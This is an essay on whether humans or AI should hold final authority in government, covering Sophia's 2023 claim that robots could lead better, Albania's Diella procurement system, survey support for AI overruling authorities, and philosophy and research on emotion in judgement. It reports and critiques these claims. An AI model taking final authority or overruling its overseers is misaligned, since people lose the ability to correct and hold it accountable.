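# Whether humans or machines should hold final authority: emotion, judgement and accountability in government

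## The question and the argument for machine rule

Whether humans or machines should hold final authority in government is a question of political philosophy that artificial intelligence (AI) has made practical. Final authority is the power to make a decision that no one else may overrule, including the decision about who decides. The argument for giving it to machines starts from an old distrust of emotion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Plato and Aristotle contrasted emotion with reason and saw emotion as an important source of irrationality, and most later theorists followed them. If emotion makes people govern badly, and machines have no emotions, it can seem to follow that machines should govern instead.

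A robot gave a short public version of this argument in Geneva on 7 July 2023. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, was closing its AI for Good summit with a press conference at which nine humanoid robots, some with their makers beside them, took questions from reporters. According to a transcript on the crowd-sourced site Cofacts, one reporter asked whether such robots might govern better than people, given the "numerous disastrous decisions made by our human leaders". Sophia, a robot built by Hanson Robotics, answered that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently and effectively than people. The United Nations' *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023) quotes the robot's reason: "We don't have the same biases or emotions that can sometimes cloud decision-making."

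Sophia's creator then disagreed. He pointed out that all of the robot's data came from humans, so it would still contain human biases however hard engineers tried to remove them. He asked whether the best decisions might come from humans and AI cooperating. DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023) reported Sophia's reply that the two together "can create an effective synergy". Dawn's *Artificial intelligence can run world ‘better than humans’* (2023) reported that Sophia also said AI would provide "unbiased data", while humans would provide emotional intelligence and creativity.

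The softened answer is strange because it keeps the claim that the data are unbiased, which the robot's creator had just denied, and drops the claim that emotion clouds decisions, which he had not disputed. The robot now says that the best decisions need emotional intelligence.

The exchange is very weak evidence of what a machine would do in office. ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* describes the questions and answers as spontaneous and unscripted, but Newsday (2023), carrying the Associated Press report, noted that the organisers did not specify how far people had scripted the answers, and that a team of writers at Hanson Robotics sometimes supplies Sophia's lines. John Breeden, in Nextgov's *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (2023), blamed the reporter. Such systems tend to follow the slant of a question, and the reporter had condemned human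 leaders in this one. The argument for machine rule doesn't depend on who or what makes it, though, and it deserves a fuller statement than Sophia gave.

### The argument, step by step

The argument for machine rule runs as follows.

1. Emotion makes the decisions of government worse.
2. Machines decide without emotion.
3. So a machine that is otherwise as capable will decide better than human leaders.
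4. Whoever decides better should have the final say.
5. So machines should have it.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are assumptions. Premise 3 is meant to follow from premises 1 and 2, and the conclusion from premises 3 and 4. Both inferences need more support than they appear to.

Philosophers and psychologists have no agreed definition of emotion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes emotions as typically felt experiences that often involve strong motivations and arise from things that matter to the person, such as dangers. Theorists largely agree on a list of components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous and wants to run. The hiker's heart speeds up, their face changes, their attention narrows to the bear, and the experience is unpleasant. Together these make up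 a typical episode of fear, but theorists disagree about which of them are essential.

On one common view, a mood differs from an emotion in having no particular object. Fear of a bear has an object, but a person can be gloomy or elated all day without being gloomy or elated about anything. Some philosophers reply that a mood does have an object, which is the whole world. Moral emotions, such as guilt, shame, indignation and compassion, respond to right and wrong or to the welfare of others.

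Given those distinctions, premise 1 is a strong claim. To support premise 3, it must mean that government would on balance do better with no emotion at all, including compassion and indignation. The uncontroversial point that a frightened minister or a judge in a foul mood sometimes decides badly is not enough. Not all the ancient critics of emotion went that far. Aristotle wanted people to educate their emotions, and held that a virtuous person feels the ones that fit the situation. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, thought anger so wicked that people should destroy it, not merely control it. Premise 1 depends on a similar judgement about every emotion.

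Whether premise 2, that machines have no emotions, is true depends on which component of emotion is essential. If fear is essentially a feeling, a machine that feels nothing has no fear. If fear is essentially an appraisal of danger, or a readiness to avoid it, then someone has to look inside the machine before answering. AI models may turn out to have functional emotions, internal states that influence their behaviour as emotions influence people, whether or not the models feel anything. Sophia's creator raised another objection. A system that learns sentencing from the past decisions of angry judges could reproduce their severity with no anger of its own. Premise 2 would then be true, but the harm described in premise 1 would still occur. The argument requires machine decisions to be free of emotion's effects, and premise 2 does not guarantee that.

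Premise 3 depends on the phrase "otherwise as capable". As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities are uneven, but the objection that machines cannot rule because they cannot reason is out of date.

The harder doubt is about judgement, the ability to decide a particular case well when no rule settles it or the rule seems to give the wrong answer. An official whose rules say to reject every late bid for a contract needs judgement when one bid is late because the government's own website crashed. More computing power is not obviously a substitute. The phrase "otherwise as capable" assumes that emotion can be removed without affecting judgement, which is true only if judgement does not draw on emotion. Premise 3 also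 assumes that people can agree on what "better" means. For a contract, it might mean the lowest price, the soundest construction or the most local jobs, and governments exist partly because citizens rank such things differently.

The claim that machines lack emotion can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, an essay published by Route Fifty, Thierry (2023), a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, argues that AI should not have executive power because it entirely lacks emotion, which is crucial for decision-making. He says intelligence without empathy or a moral compass makes "the perfect psychopath", and imagines a powerful system, ordered to resolve the climate crisis, whose first solution is to reduce the human population drastically. Thierry accepts premise 2 as firmly as any supporter of machine rule but rejects premise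 1, so evidence that machines do have something like emotions would damage both arguments. His climate example also supports his case less than he suggests. The imagined system goes wrong because its orders left out something everyone took for granted, that people should stay alive, and the dispute is about whether only emotion could have supplied what was missing.

Premise 4 differs in kind from the first three, which are about how emotions, machines and decisions work, so evidence can count for or against them. Premise 4 is about who ought to have power, and no amount of evidence that machines decide well can establish it. Survey answers roughly reflect this difference. In a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, which is close to premise 3. CIP's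 *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% thought an AI should set aside existing rules or overrule the authorities when its calculations show that this would turn out better, which is closer to premise 4. These numbers are shaky. The same review reports that 58% agreed that AI could decide better than *local* elected representatives, far more than 36.6%. Still, a person can believe that AI could make better decisions than representatives without believing that it should overrule the authorities.

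There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Premise 3 compares a machine with human leaders, but not with human leaders who have the machine's advice, the arrangement Sophia's second answer recommended. If that combination decides best, premise 4 implies that the combination should have the final say, which is not what the argument's supporters intended. To conclude that "machines should have it", they must also show that the machine decides better than the assisted human.

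### Four roles for a machine

"Letting a machine decide" can mean several different arrangements. Public procurement, in which governments buy from private firms, shows the differences well, and Albania has been trying out AI for it. Suppose the Albanian government wants a bridge, and five firms bid to build it.

A machine *informs* when it gathers the facts and leaves everything else to people. Prime Minister Edi Rama described this kind of work for Diella, Albania's AI system, in a speech printed in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He said that it would draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on every business, so that firms would no longer have to collect the papers themselves. A machine *recommends* when it also ranks the five bids, and an official who is free to disagree signs the award. It *decides subject to appeal*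 when its ranking settles the award without an official's signature, but a losing firm can complain to people who can reverse the result. It *decides without appeal* when the losing firm has no one to appeal to.

A machine has final authority only if its decisions can't be appealed, and it has final authority in the full sense only if no one can take the job back. If parliament can repeal the law that put the machine in charge of bridges, the machine's decision on this bridge is final, but people still control who decides about bridges. That control is little comfort to the four losing firms, but it matters a great deal to the country.

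Albania's government has at different times described nearly the whole range. In September 2025 Rama gave the title of minister to Diella, until then a chatbot that helped citizens use a government website. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* called this a leap from helper to decision-maker, but added that the government would not hand procurement over to Diella exclusively. When Rama later presented a new purchasing system, the Media and Information Agency summarised his position as technology supporting every step while humans make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* also reported him as saying that, contrary to the first announcement, the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen and anyone with concerns could check it manually. Such checks are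 welcome and let a losing firm see how it lost, but the machine still has final authority unless the firm can also appeal to somebody who can change the result.

A year after Diella's appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role in tenders remained unclear, and the head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

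The Albanian case offers a related argument for machine rule, that machines have no self-interest. In a prerecorded video played in parliament, Diella's avatar said it had no ambitions or personal interests and promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption. Sophia's first answer had instead named bias and emotion, but self-interest and emotion are related. William James, the psychologist whose 1884 article helped to establish the modern category of emotion, listed greed as an emotion alongside fear and anger, according to *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The objection that Sophia's creator made also applies to the Albanian version, because the people behind a machine can be greedy even if the machine is not. Prosecutors are investigating officials of the state agency that built and runs Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, though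 nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella's platform to do it.

*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a survey in the UK and Japan that found people open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions over to it. Thierry draws the line at the same place, between adviser and executive manager. That line puts a machine whose awards a tribunal can reverse on the same side as one whose awards no one can reverse, though there are reasons to treat them differently.

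### Better, entitled, answerable

Arguments about machine rule often mix up three questions: who would make better decisions, who has the right to decide, and who can answer for the decision.

The bridge example shows that a decision-maker can have good judgement, legitimacy or accountability without having all three. A machine might pick the best of the five bids every time, and so decide better than the ministry, but still lack legitimacy, the moral right to exercise power over people, which is distinct from being effective or being obeyed. A consultant who was excellent at choosing builders would likewise have no right to award the ministry's contracts. Suppose that parliament passes a law giving the machine the job, that this is enough to give it the right to decide, and that the bridge then falls down. Accountability means being obliged to explain a decision to those affected and to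 bear consequences for it, and it is unclear what consequence a machine could bear. This worry was behind IBM's 1979 maxim that a computer must never make a management decision. A human minister can have the right to decide and a career to lose, and still choose the worst bid.

Each question needs different kinds of evidence. Experiments that give people and AI systems the same cases can help settle who decides better, if there is an agreed way to measure decisions. They cannot settle who has the right to decide, because that depends on what people owe one another and on what could make one person's decision binding on another. Who can answer for a decision depends largely on law and institutions, which a country can change.

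In Albania that last question has already reached the courts. The government never named a person legally responsible for any decisions Diella makes, and the opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who should be responsible. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana quoted by ABC Color, thinks it should be a specific, named human being.

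## How emotion leads rulers and judges astray

Premise 1 of the argument for machine rule, that emotion makes government decisions worse, has had far more distinguished support than the rest of the argument. Plato, Aristotle, Seneca, James Madison and Max Weber each held some version of it, and psychologists and economists have since measured parts of it. The older writers disagreed about how emotion harms decisions and proposed different remedies, all of which left people in charge.

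### The old complaint and its cures

In the *Republic*, Plato divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, the part that gets angry and cares about honour. Only reason can look after the good of the whole person, so reason should rule, with spirit as its ally. Plato's example is Leontius, who passes the bodies of executed criminals, wants to look, struggles with himself, and finally runs up to them, cursing his eyes. His anger sides with reason against his appetite. Cities go wrong in the same way as souls, and the worst ruler is the tyrant, whose lusts rule him and who robs the city to satisfy them. Plato's remedy is education. Future rulers train in music and gymnastics as children, study mathematics through their twenties, and take full charge only at fifty, after fifteen years in lesser offices. They own no property and have no families of their own, so they have less reason to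 be greedy or partial.

Aristotle had less faith than Plato in the well-trained ruler. In *Politics*, he sets out the case against giving one man unlimited power, including the warning that passion "perverts the minds of rulers, even when they are the best of men", while law is "reason unaffected by desire" (in Benjamin Jowett's translation). The Greek word for "passion" here is *thumos*, which another translator renders as "anger". It is also Plato's word for spirit, the part of the soul he wanted as reason's ally, but in this passage it corrupts good rulers. Aristotle adds that doctors who fall ill call in other doctors because they don't trust their own judgement when they are the patient. Emotion is a problem here because it makes people partial, and the remedy is a rule that they make before they know whose case it will decide.

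The law in this passage doesn't decide everything, though its lack of desires makes it look like a forerunner of the ruling machine. Aristotle lets magistrates use their discretion in applying it to particular cases, and lets people amend it when experience suggests something better. His account of equity, the correction of a law that fails because it is general, takes this further. He also opens the next chapter by allowing that the case against one-man rule may hold for some peoples and not for others.

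Seneca saw angry rulers up close, living through Caligula's reign and later serving as Nero's tutor and adviser. *On Anger* defines anger as a desire to punish, which makes it especially dangerous in people whose job is to punish. The first book tells of Gnaeus Piso, a commander who sentenced a soldier to death for returning from leave without his companion. Piso assumed the soldier had murdered him. The soldier was already stretching out his neck when the companion turned up alive. The centurion in charge stopped the execution and took both men back to Piso, who sentenced all three to death: the soldier because he had already been condemned, the companion for causing the condemnation, and the centurion for disobeying an order. Piso could still reason, but he used his reasoning to justify a punishment he had already decided on.

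In *Of Anger*, Seneca's cure for anger is self-command. He thinks this is possible because anger, unlike a soldier's pallor or shaking knees before battle, needs the mind's consent. A person has to accept that someone has wronged them and that revenge is in order, and they can refuse to accept this. His main practical advice is to wait, and he says those who can't drive anger out should at least restrain it.

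Madison worried more about the public than about rulers. Thomas Jefferson had suggested that two branches of government should be able to call a convention of the people when they agreed that the constitution needed correcting. Madison replied in *Federalist 49* that the members of such a convention would mostly be parties to the dispute, so that "the passions, therefore, not the reason, of the public would sit in judgment". He concluded that the public's reason ought to control the government, which ought in turn to control the public's passions. His remedy was to separate the branches, have each check the others, and keep appeals to the whole people for great and rare occasions.

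Madison and Aristotle disagree about crowds. Aristotle thought a large body of citizens was harder to corrupt than one man, since they are unlikely to all lose their tempers at once. Madison wrote in *Federalist 55* that if every Athenian citizen had been a Socrates, the assembly would still have been a mob. But Madison wanted the public to venerate the government, and he thought even the most rational government needed that feeling on its side. One of his reasons for making appeals to the people rare was that frequent ones would wear this veneration away.

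The German sociologist Max Weber comes closest to describing a machine. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, list the features of his model: a hierarchy of professional, disciplined officials, chosen on merit, who follow rules and treat everyone impersonally. The model is an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified picture to compare with real offices. Weber wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it eliminates love, hatred and whatever else escapes calculation. On this view, emotion makes officials unpredictable. A merchant can plan for a customs officer who is always strict, but not for one who is strict only on bad days. Weber's remedy is to give officials rules, files, a salary and a superior, so that their feelings hardly matter.

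In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Max Weber said that an official should work *sine ira et studio*, without anger or favour, whereas a political leader should take a stand, fight for it with passion and answer personally for the result. He thought that people with the virtues of a good official made bad and irresponsible political leaders. A machine that perfectly fitted his model of an official would make an excellent civil servant, but he would not have given it final authority.

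Defenders of machine authority can fairly reply that each of these remedies still leaves a person with feelings somewhere in the system, whether a magistrate, a legislator or a badly educated philosopher. A machine would be the first remedy to remove emotion instead of containing it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm emotion still does after centuries of laws, offices and training, and on whether it also does any good.

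### The case against kindness

Premise 1 condemns kind emotions as well as anger and lust, which are easier to criticise. The best-known case against a kind emotion is *Against Empathy* (2016), in which the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy, by which he means feeling what you believe another person feels, is a poor guide to moral and political decisions. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People also feel empathy more readily for those who resemble them, or who are attractive or close by. And nobody feels a million times worse about a million deaths than about one, so empathy doesn't reflect how many people are affected.

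One of Bloom's examples is a prison furlough programme in Massachusetts. In 1987 Willie Horton, a murderer who had failed to return from a weekend's leave, raped a woman and attacked her fiancé. The case helped to end the programme and to defeat Michael Dukakis, the state's governor, in his campaign for president. Bloom considers the possibility that the programme had reduced crime overall by helping prisoners to resettle. Ending it would then have led to more victims, but nobody could have identified them, just as nobody could empathise with the people who were not attacked because of the programme.

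Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested the point about numbers in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid people five dollars to fill in questionnaires, then gave them a chance to donate some of it to a children's charity. Some participants read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. In one experiment, those who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, those who read the statistics gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations.

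The researchers also tested whether thinking harder would correct the distorting effect of feeling on giving. Before asking for donations, they had some people work through arithmetic problems and others answer questions about their feelings. The arithmetic group gave Rokia about half as much as the other group did, and gave no more to the millions. Calculation removed the bias by making people give equally little to everyone, which weakens the case for premise 1.

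The sums and samples in these experiments were small, and the effect may not be real. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the first experiment with about a thousand people, they found no difference between the identified child and the statistics. Bloom's argument still holds, since it also rests on cases like Horton's and on the fact that feelings don't scale with numbers.

Bloom's argument is narrower than premise 1, however. The subtitle of his book is *The Case for Rational Compassion*. He wants people to keep caring about others, which he thinks is possible without sharing their pain, and to use reason to decide how. But compassion is an emotion too, so a government run on Bloom's principles would do without empathy but rely more heavily on compassion than present governments do.

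### Judges and football

Bloom's subject is what psychologists call integral emotion, which is caused by the matter being decided, such as a judge's pity for the defendant or anger at the defendant's cruelty. Incidental emotion is carried over from something unrelated, such as anger about a parking ticket. The distinction matters a great deal to premise 1 because an integral emotion may respond to something that ought to count, such as the cruelty. An incidental emotion carries no information about the case, so any effect it has on the decision is an error under any theory of justice.

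*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews a wide range of experiments and field studies in which factors outside the law influenced judges. The cleanest evidence on emotion unrelated to the case comes from Louisiana. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) compares the sentences that judges gave young offenders with the results of the Louisiana State University (LSU) football team, which has a huge and devoted following in the state. The study covers 9,234 first-time offenders aged 10 to 17, sentenced by 209 judges during the football seasons from 1996 to 2012.

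A team loses more in some seasons than in others, and sentencing also changes over time, so simply comparing weeks after wins with weeks after losses could mislead. Eren and Mocan therefore used the Las Vegas betting odds to measure what fans expected. LSU was the favourite by four points or more in 122 Saturday games and lost 14 of them. Given the odds, which of those games it lost should be close to random. The courts also assign cases to judges by computerised lottery, so a run of severe judges is an unlikely explanation.

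In the working week after one of these upsets, judges gave sentences about 32 days longer, a 6% increase on the average of 514 days. Unexpected wins made no detectable difference, and neither did losses in games that bookmakers had expected to be close. The effect was gone by the second week. The results of other prominent college teams had no effect, and neither did LSU games that had not yet been played.

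Nobody asked the judges how they felt, so the evidence that emotion affected them comes from which judges gave longer sentences and when. Judges who had taken their first degree at LSU added 72 days to sentences after an upset loss, while graduates of other universities added 11, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The increase was about 50 days when LSU had been ranked in the country's top ten before the game and about 25 otherwise. Both differences are what one would expect if disappointment were the cause. Eren and Mocan can't completely rule out that prosecutors, lawyers or the defendants themselves were behaving differently that week.

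Sentences rose by about 43 days for black defendants and 5 days for white defendants, a gap that is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. In the data as a whole, Eren and Mocan found no difference between the sentences of black and white defendants after allowing for the offence and other factors. If the gap is real, the judges revealed a bias when they were upset that did not show in their sentencing on ordinary days.

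The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 14 football games, and the data are compatible with anything from about 6 extra days to about 58. The upsets also had no effect on the most serious choice, whether to put the young person in custody or on probation. They happened less than once a season, so football can explain very little of what happens in Louisiana's courts. Still, if the central estimate is right, the 781 sentences passed in the weeks after upsets included nearly 70 extra years of custody or probation in total. Sick children, bad marriages and long drives to work may also affect judges' sentences, but their effects are harder to measure because there are no betting odds to show when they were unexpected.

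These results count against Seneca's view that the mind can refuse its consent to anger, because he assumed that people know they are angry and why. According to a review by Lerner and colleagues that Eren and Mocan quote, anger from one situation makes people want to blame someone in another, and the carry-over "occurs without awareness". A judge who doesn't realise that anger over a football match is affecting a case can't guard against it.

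### The hungry judges

A more famous study supports the argument for machine rule much less than its fame suggests. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days, mostly on prisoners' requests for parole. The judges spent about six minutes on each case and stopped twice a day to eat. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and just after each break, but the rate fell steadily to nearly zero by the end of each session. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making one decision after another tires judges, and that a tired judge takes the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

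Their conclusion holds only if the order of cases was unrelated to the merits of the cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the two were related. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually went last. The original researchers replied that the pattern persisted after they controlled for legal representation, but they did not report how much of it remained.

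Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a simulated judge who never tires and decides every case on its merits could produce much the same drop in granted requests before lunch. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2. A judge with five minutes left before lunch might therefore pick up another case only if it looks short. In Glöckner's simulation, 46% of the refusals would fit into that gap but only 12% of the grants, so the last cases before lunch are nearly all refusals and the grants pile up just after it. This assumes that judges can guess roughly how long a case will take, which Danziger and colleagues, who ran the original study, deny. Without that foresight, the simulated drop shrank to about 15%, and it came from the way they had trimmed their data.

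Glöckner also thought the original effect was too big to believe. It is about twice the size psychologists conventionally call large, but mental depletion, the proposed cause, has little or no effect in laboratory studies.

New data from the same parole system suggest that there is an effect, but a smaller one than the original study found. For *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original researchers, collected 804 further rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The rate of parole fell from 60% to around 30% as a session went on. The decline appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and the team found little sign that judges were managing their time as Glöckner had proposed. They also followed the prisoners after release and found that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole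 cut the chance of a return to prison by about 0.6 points. If so, the refusals late in a session were unfair to the prisoners and also led to more crime. That result depends on the order of cases being effectively random, which the critics dispute.

Even if the whole effect is real, it may have little to do with emotion. Hunger and tiredness are not emotions, and Meier and colleagues list mood as only one of several possible causes. The study supports a different argument for machines, that they don't get tired, though giving judges food would solve much of that problem.

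The hungry-judge story is nonetheless still often cited in the debate about AI in law. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who answered worries about biased algorithms by pointing out that judges are biased too, citing hunger and football. Chatziathanasiou objects that the hungry-judge story makes courts look so arbitrary that almost any machine would seem an improvement, and that people should not damage trust in courts on such weak evidence. He is right about the original figure of nearly zero, which nobody should repeat as a fact about judges, but his objection doesn't apply to the football study.

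### Feelings about the case itself

Premise 1 also needs evidence against integral emotion, and the studies on this are harder to interpret. In autumn 2001, Jennifer Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff ran an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They published it in 2003 as *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. Some participants saw news material chosen to make them angry about the attacks of 11 September, and wrote about what made them angry. Others saw material chosen to frighten them, and wrote about what frightened them. Everyone then estimated the chances of various bad events in the coming year.

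Frightened people thought the risks were higher and planned more precautions, while angry people thought the risks were lower. Anger also increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, and fear increased support for better relations with Muslim countries. The same pattern appeared in people who were already angry or afraid before the experiment began.

A few minutes of news footage can therefore change what citizens believe and what they ask their government to do. But the two emotions had opposite effects, which makes it hard to treat "emotion" as a single source of error. On average, participants put their own chance of being hurt by terrorism within a year at about one in five, which was far too high. The angry participants gave lower estimates and so were closer to the truth, though presumably by luck. No later event could show whether deportation or diplomacy was the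 better policy, because that depends partly on what people value.

Judges are supposed to be better than the public at setting such feelings aside. American federal judges swear to do justice "without respect to persons", and when senators asked Elena Kagan, then a Supreme Court nominee, whether a judge should ever rely on feelings, she replied that it's "law all the way down". In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave real judges hypothetical cases, on matters from illegal immigration to credit card debt, to test whether feelings about the people involved affected their rulings. They concluded that judges can't put those feelings aside.

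This is the best evidence for premise 1 on integral emotion. Litigants with the same legal claim should get the same answer, however likeable they are. Wistrich and colleagues add that judges may well feel more for people who share their politics or culture, which is Bloom's complaint about bias applied to the courtroom. Because courts follow precedent, a ruling swayed by sympathy can also bind strangers in later cases.

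The experiments measure whether feelings change rulings, but calling the change a mistake also requires a view about what the judge should have considered. That is easy to settle where the law is clear. Where it is open, a judge who feels for a litigant may have noticed a hardship that the rule's drafters overlooked. Supreme Court Justice William Brennan credited his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which gave people on welfare a right to a hearing before officials stopped their payments, to his empathy for those who might lose the money by mistake. Wistrich and colleagues present him as a rare exception among judges, most of whom say emotion should have no part in their work. Philosophers are also split, and Martha Nussbaum and Amia Srinivasan disagree even about whether anger at injustice is worth having.

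Nobody has to settle any of this to interpret the football study, since no theory of juvenile justice would justify a teenager serving an extra month because LSU lost. The evidence against incidental emotion is therefore much stronger, although the measured effects are modest and some of the remedies are cheap. Meier and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks for judges, and a court could also compare a judge's sentences with that judge's usual practice. Anyone who wants to remove emotion from government altogether would have to show that Brennan's sympathy was the same kind of error as a judge's bad mood after a football loss, and none of these experiments was designed to test that.

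## What emotion contributes to sound judgement

Justice Brennan believed that sympathy for people on welfare helped him see what they were owed under the law. People who defend emotion in this way may be making any of three claims, each with different consequences for machines. The first is that reasoning alone can't give anyone a goal. The second is that people who lose their emotions make bad decisions even when their intelligence is intact. The third is that people perceive what matters through their emotions, much as they perceive objects through sight.

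### Reason and ends

Philosophers since Plato had described a combat between reason and passion and told people to side with reason. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no such combat could happen, because reason alone can't motivate anyone to act.

Hume's argument starts from two kinds of reasoning. One concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant can add up what he owes, but the total won't move him to act unless he wants to pay. The other concerns causes and effects. A minister can use it to work out that a dam will flood a valley, but if she cares about neither the valley nor anything else the flood would touch, knowing this won't move her to support or oppose the dam. According to Hume, people begin to want or fear something when they expect pleasure or pain from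 it. When they then work out what would cause it, they come to want or fear the cause too.

Hume next argues that only an impulse can hold back another impulse. If reasoning produces none, it can't resist a passion, and when people say that reason has overcome a passion, a different passion must have done so. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argues separately that passions can't be false. A belief represents the world and may get it wrong, but he thought that a person's anger, like their height, represents nothing. A passion can rest on a mistaken belief or lead someone to choose means that won't work, but then the error is in the belief. In Hume's view, it isn't contrary to reason for someone who makes no such error to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

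Few later theorists accept Hume's claim that anger represents nothing, since an angry person is usually angry about something. But his argument about motives doesn't depend on that claim, and in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* he applies the argument to morality. He points out that moral beliefs move people to act. If reason alone never does, then moral rules can't be conclusions of reason alone.

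Hume also explained why this seems wrong. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people know them "more by their effects" than by any feeling, and mistake them for reason. People call it strength of mind when calm passions overcome violent ones. A judge who controls her temper in order to be fair therefore still has a passion, the steady desire to be fair. Most of what Seneca and Madison wanted from rulers is calm passion of this kind, and a government with no emotion in Hume's broad sense would lose the desire to be fair as well as the temper.

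If a passion can exist with hardly any feeling, Hume's argument shows that a decision-maker, including a machine, needs goals that its reasoning did not supply, but not that it has to feel anything.

Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), held that reason can supply moral goals by itself. Everyone acts on some principle, and they can use reason to test whether they could will that everyone else act on it too. Kant imagines a prosperous man who sees others in misery and thinks, "What concern is it of mine?" Kant allows that the human race could survive if everyone thought like this, and might even do better than if people praised sympathy and then cheated one another. But the man can't consistently will such a world, because he may one day need help and would have ruled out any hope of getting it. So he has a duty to help others, whatever he feels.

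Kant intended this law to bind every rational being, not only humans, which makes him the most useful of the great philosophers to supporters of machine rule. He describes a "holy will", which always agrees with reason because it has no competing inclinations. A machine that reasoned perfectly and had no desires might resemble one. But the prosperous man's case fits a machine badly. He contradicts himself only because he may need other people, and a ruler with no needs could will universal indifference without contradiction. A Kantian would do better to start from another version of the law, which forbids treating humanity merely as a means, but would then have to persuade sceptics that reason alone establishes it.

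Kant also gave feeling a larger role in morality than his reputation suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, he thought that grasping the moral law produces a feeling of respect, though scholars still dispute whether people are moved to act by that feeling or by reason alone, with the feeling only accompanying it. He didn't think a formal procedure could settle every case. In his view, applying the law takes judgement, a talent that can't be reduced to rules, and some sensitivity to other people's feelings. Someone without that sensitivity might not notice that a kind act was condescending.

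Hume's followers still ask how reasoning alone could move anyone to act. Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, argues that this is not a separate difficulty, because a rational person needs no special mechanism to act on a good reason, just as they need none to believe the conclusion of a sound argument. If someone sees the reason and doesn't act, she says, something such as rage, grief or illness has got in the way. Paul Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, replies that the comparison fails because acting on a reason sets a body in motion and believing a conclusion doesn't, so she still has to explain where the motion comes from.

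Russell's argument is the stronger one about people, but his question is much easier to answer for machines, because an engineer can connect a program's output to a payment system or a prison door. The remaining question is which output is right. If Hume is correct, somebody has to give the machine its goals. If Kant is correct, the machine might derive its moral goals itself, but in more than two centuries Kantians have not produced a derivation that convinces everyone else.

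### Elliot and the card decks

Hume was writing about what reasoning can do in principle. A patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), seemed to show what happens in practice when someone loses emotion but can still reason. Surgeons had removed a tumour that was pressing on Elliot's frontal lobes, along with the tissue it had damaged. Afterwards he did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and could describe sensible ways to handle a social problem and predict the consequences of each.

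His life still fell apart. At work he could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, put his savings into a bad business venture, went bankrupt, and divorced twice. He told Damasio all this without distress, and said that subjects that used to stir him no longer did. After producing plenty of options in one test, he remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

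Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, "somatic" meaning "of the body". According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the body reacts when things go well or badly, and the brain stores a link between the situation and the reaction. This depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. When a similar situation comes up, the link revives the reaction or, more often, triggers a simulation of it in the brain that bypasses the body (the "as-if body loop"). The person gets a gut feeling and rejects bad options before reasoning starts. On this account, Elliot had lost these markers, so he couldn't reject any options this way and had to weigh them all.

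Gut feelings don't always help. Damasio describes another patient with similar brain damage who was driving on an icy road when the driver ahead panicked, braked and spun off it. The patient drove calmly over the same patch. But the next day, he spent nearly half an hour weighing up two possible dates for his next appointment.

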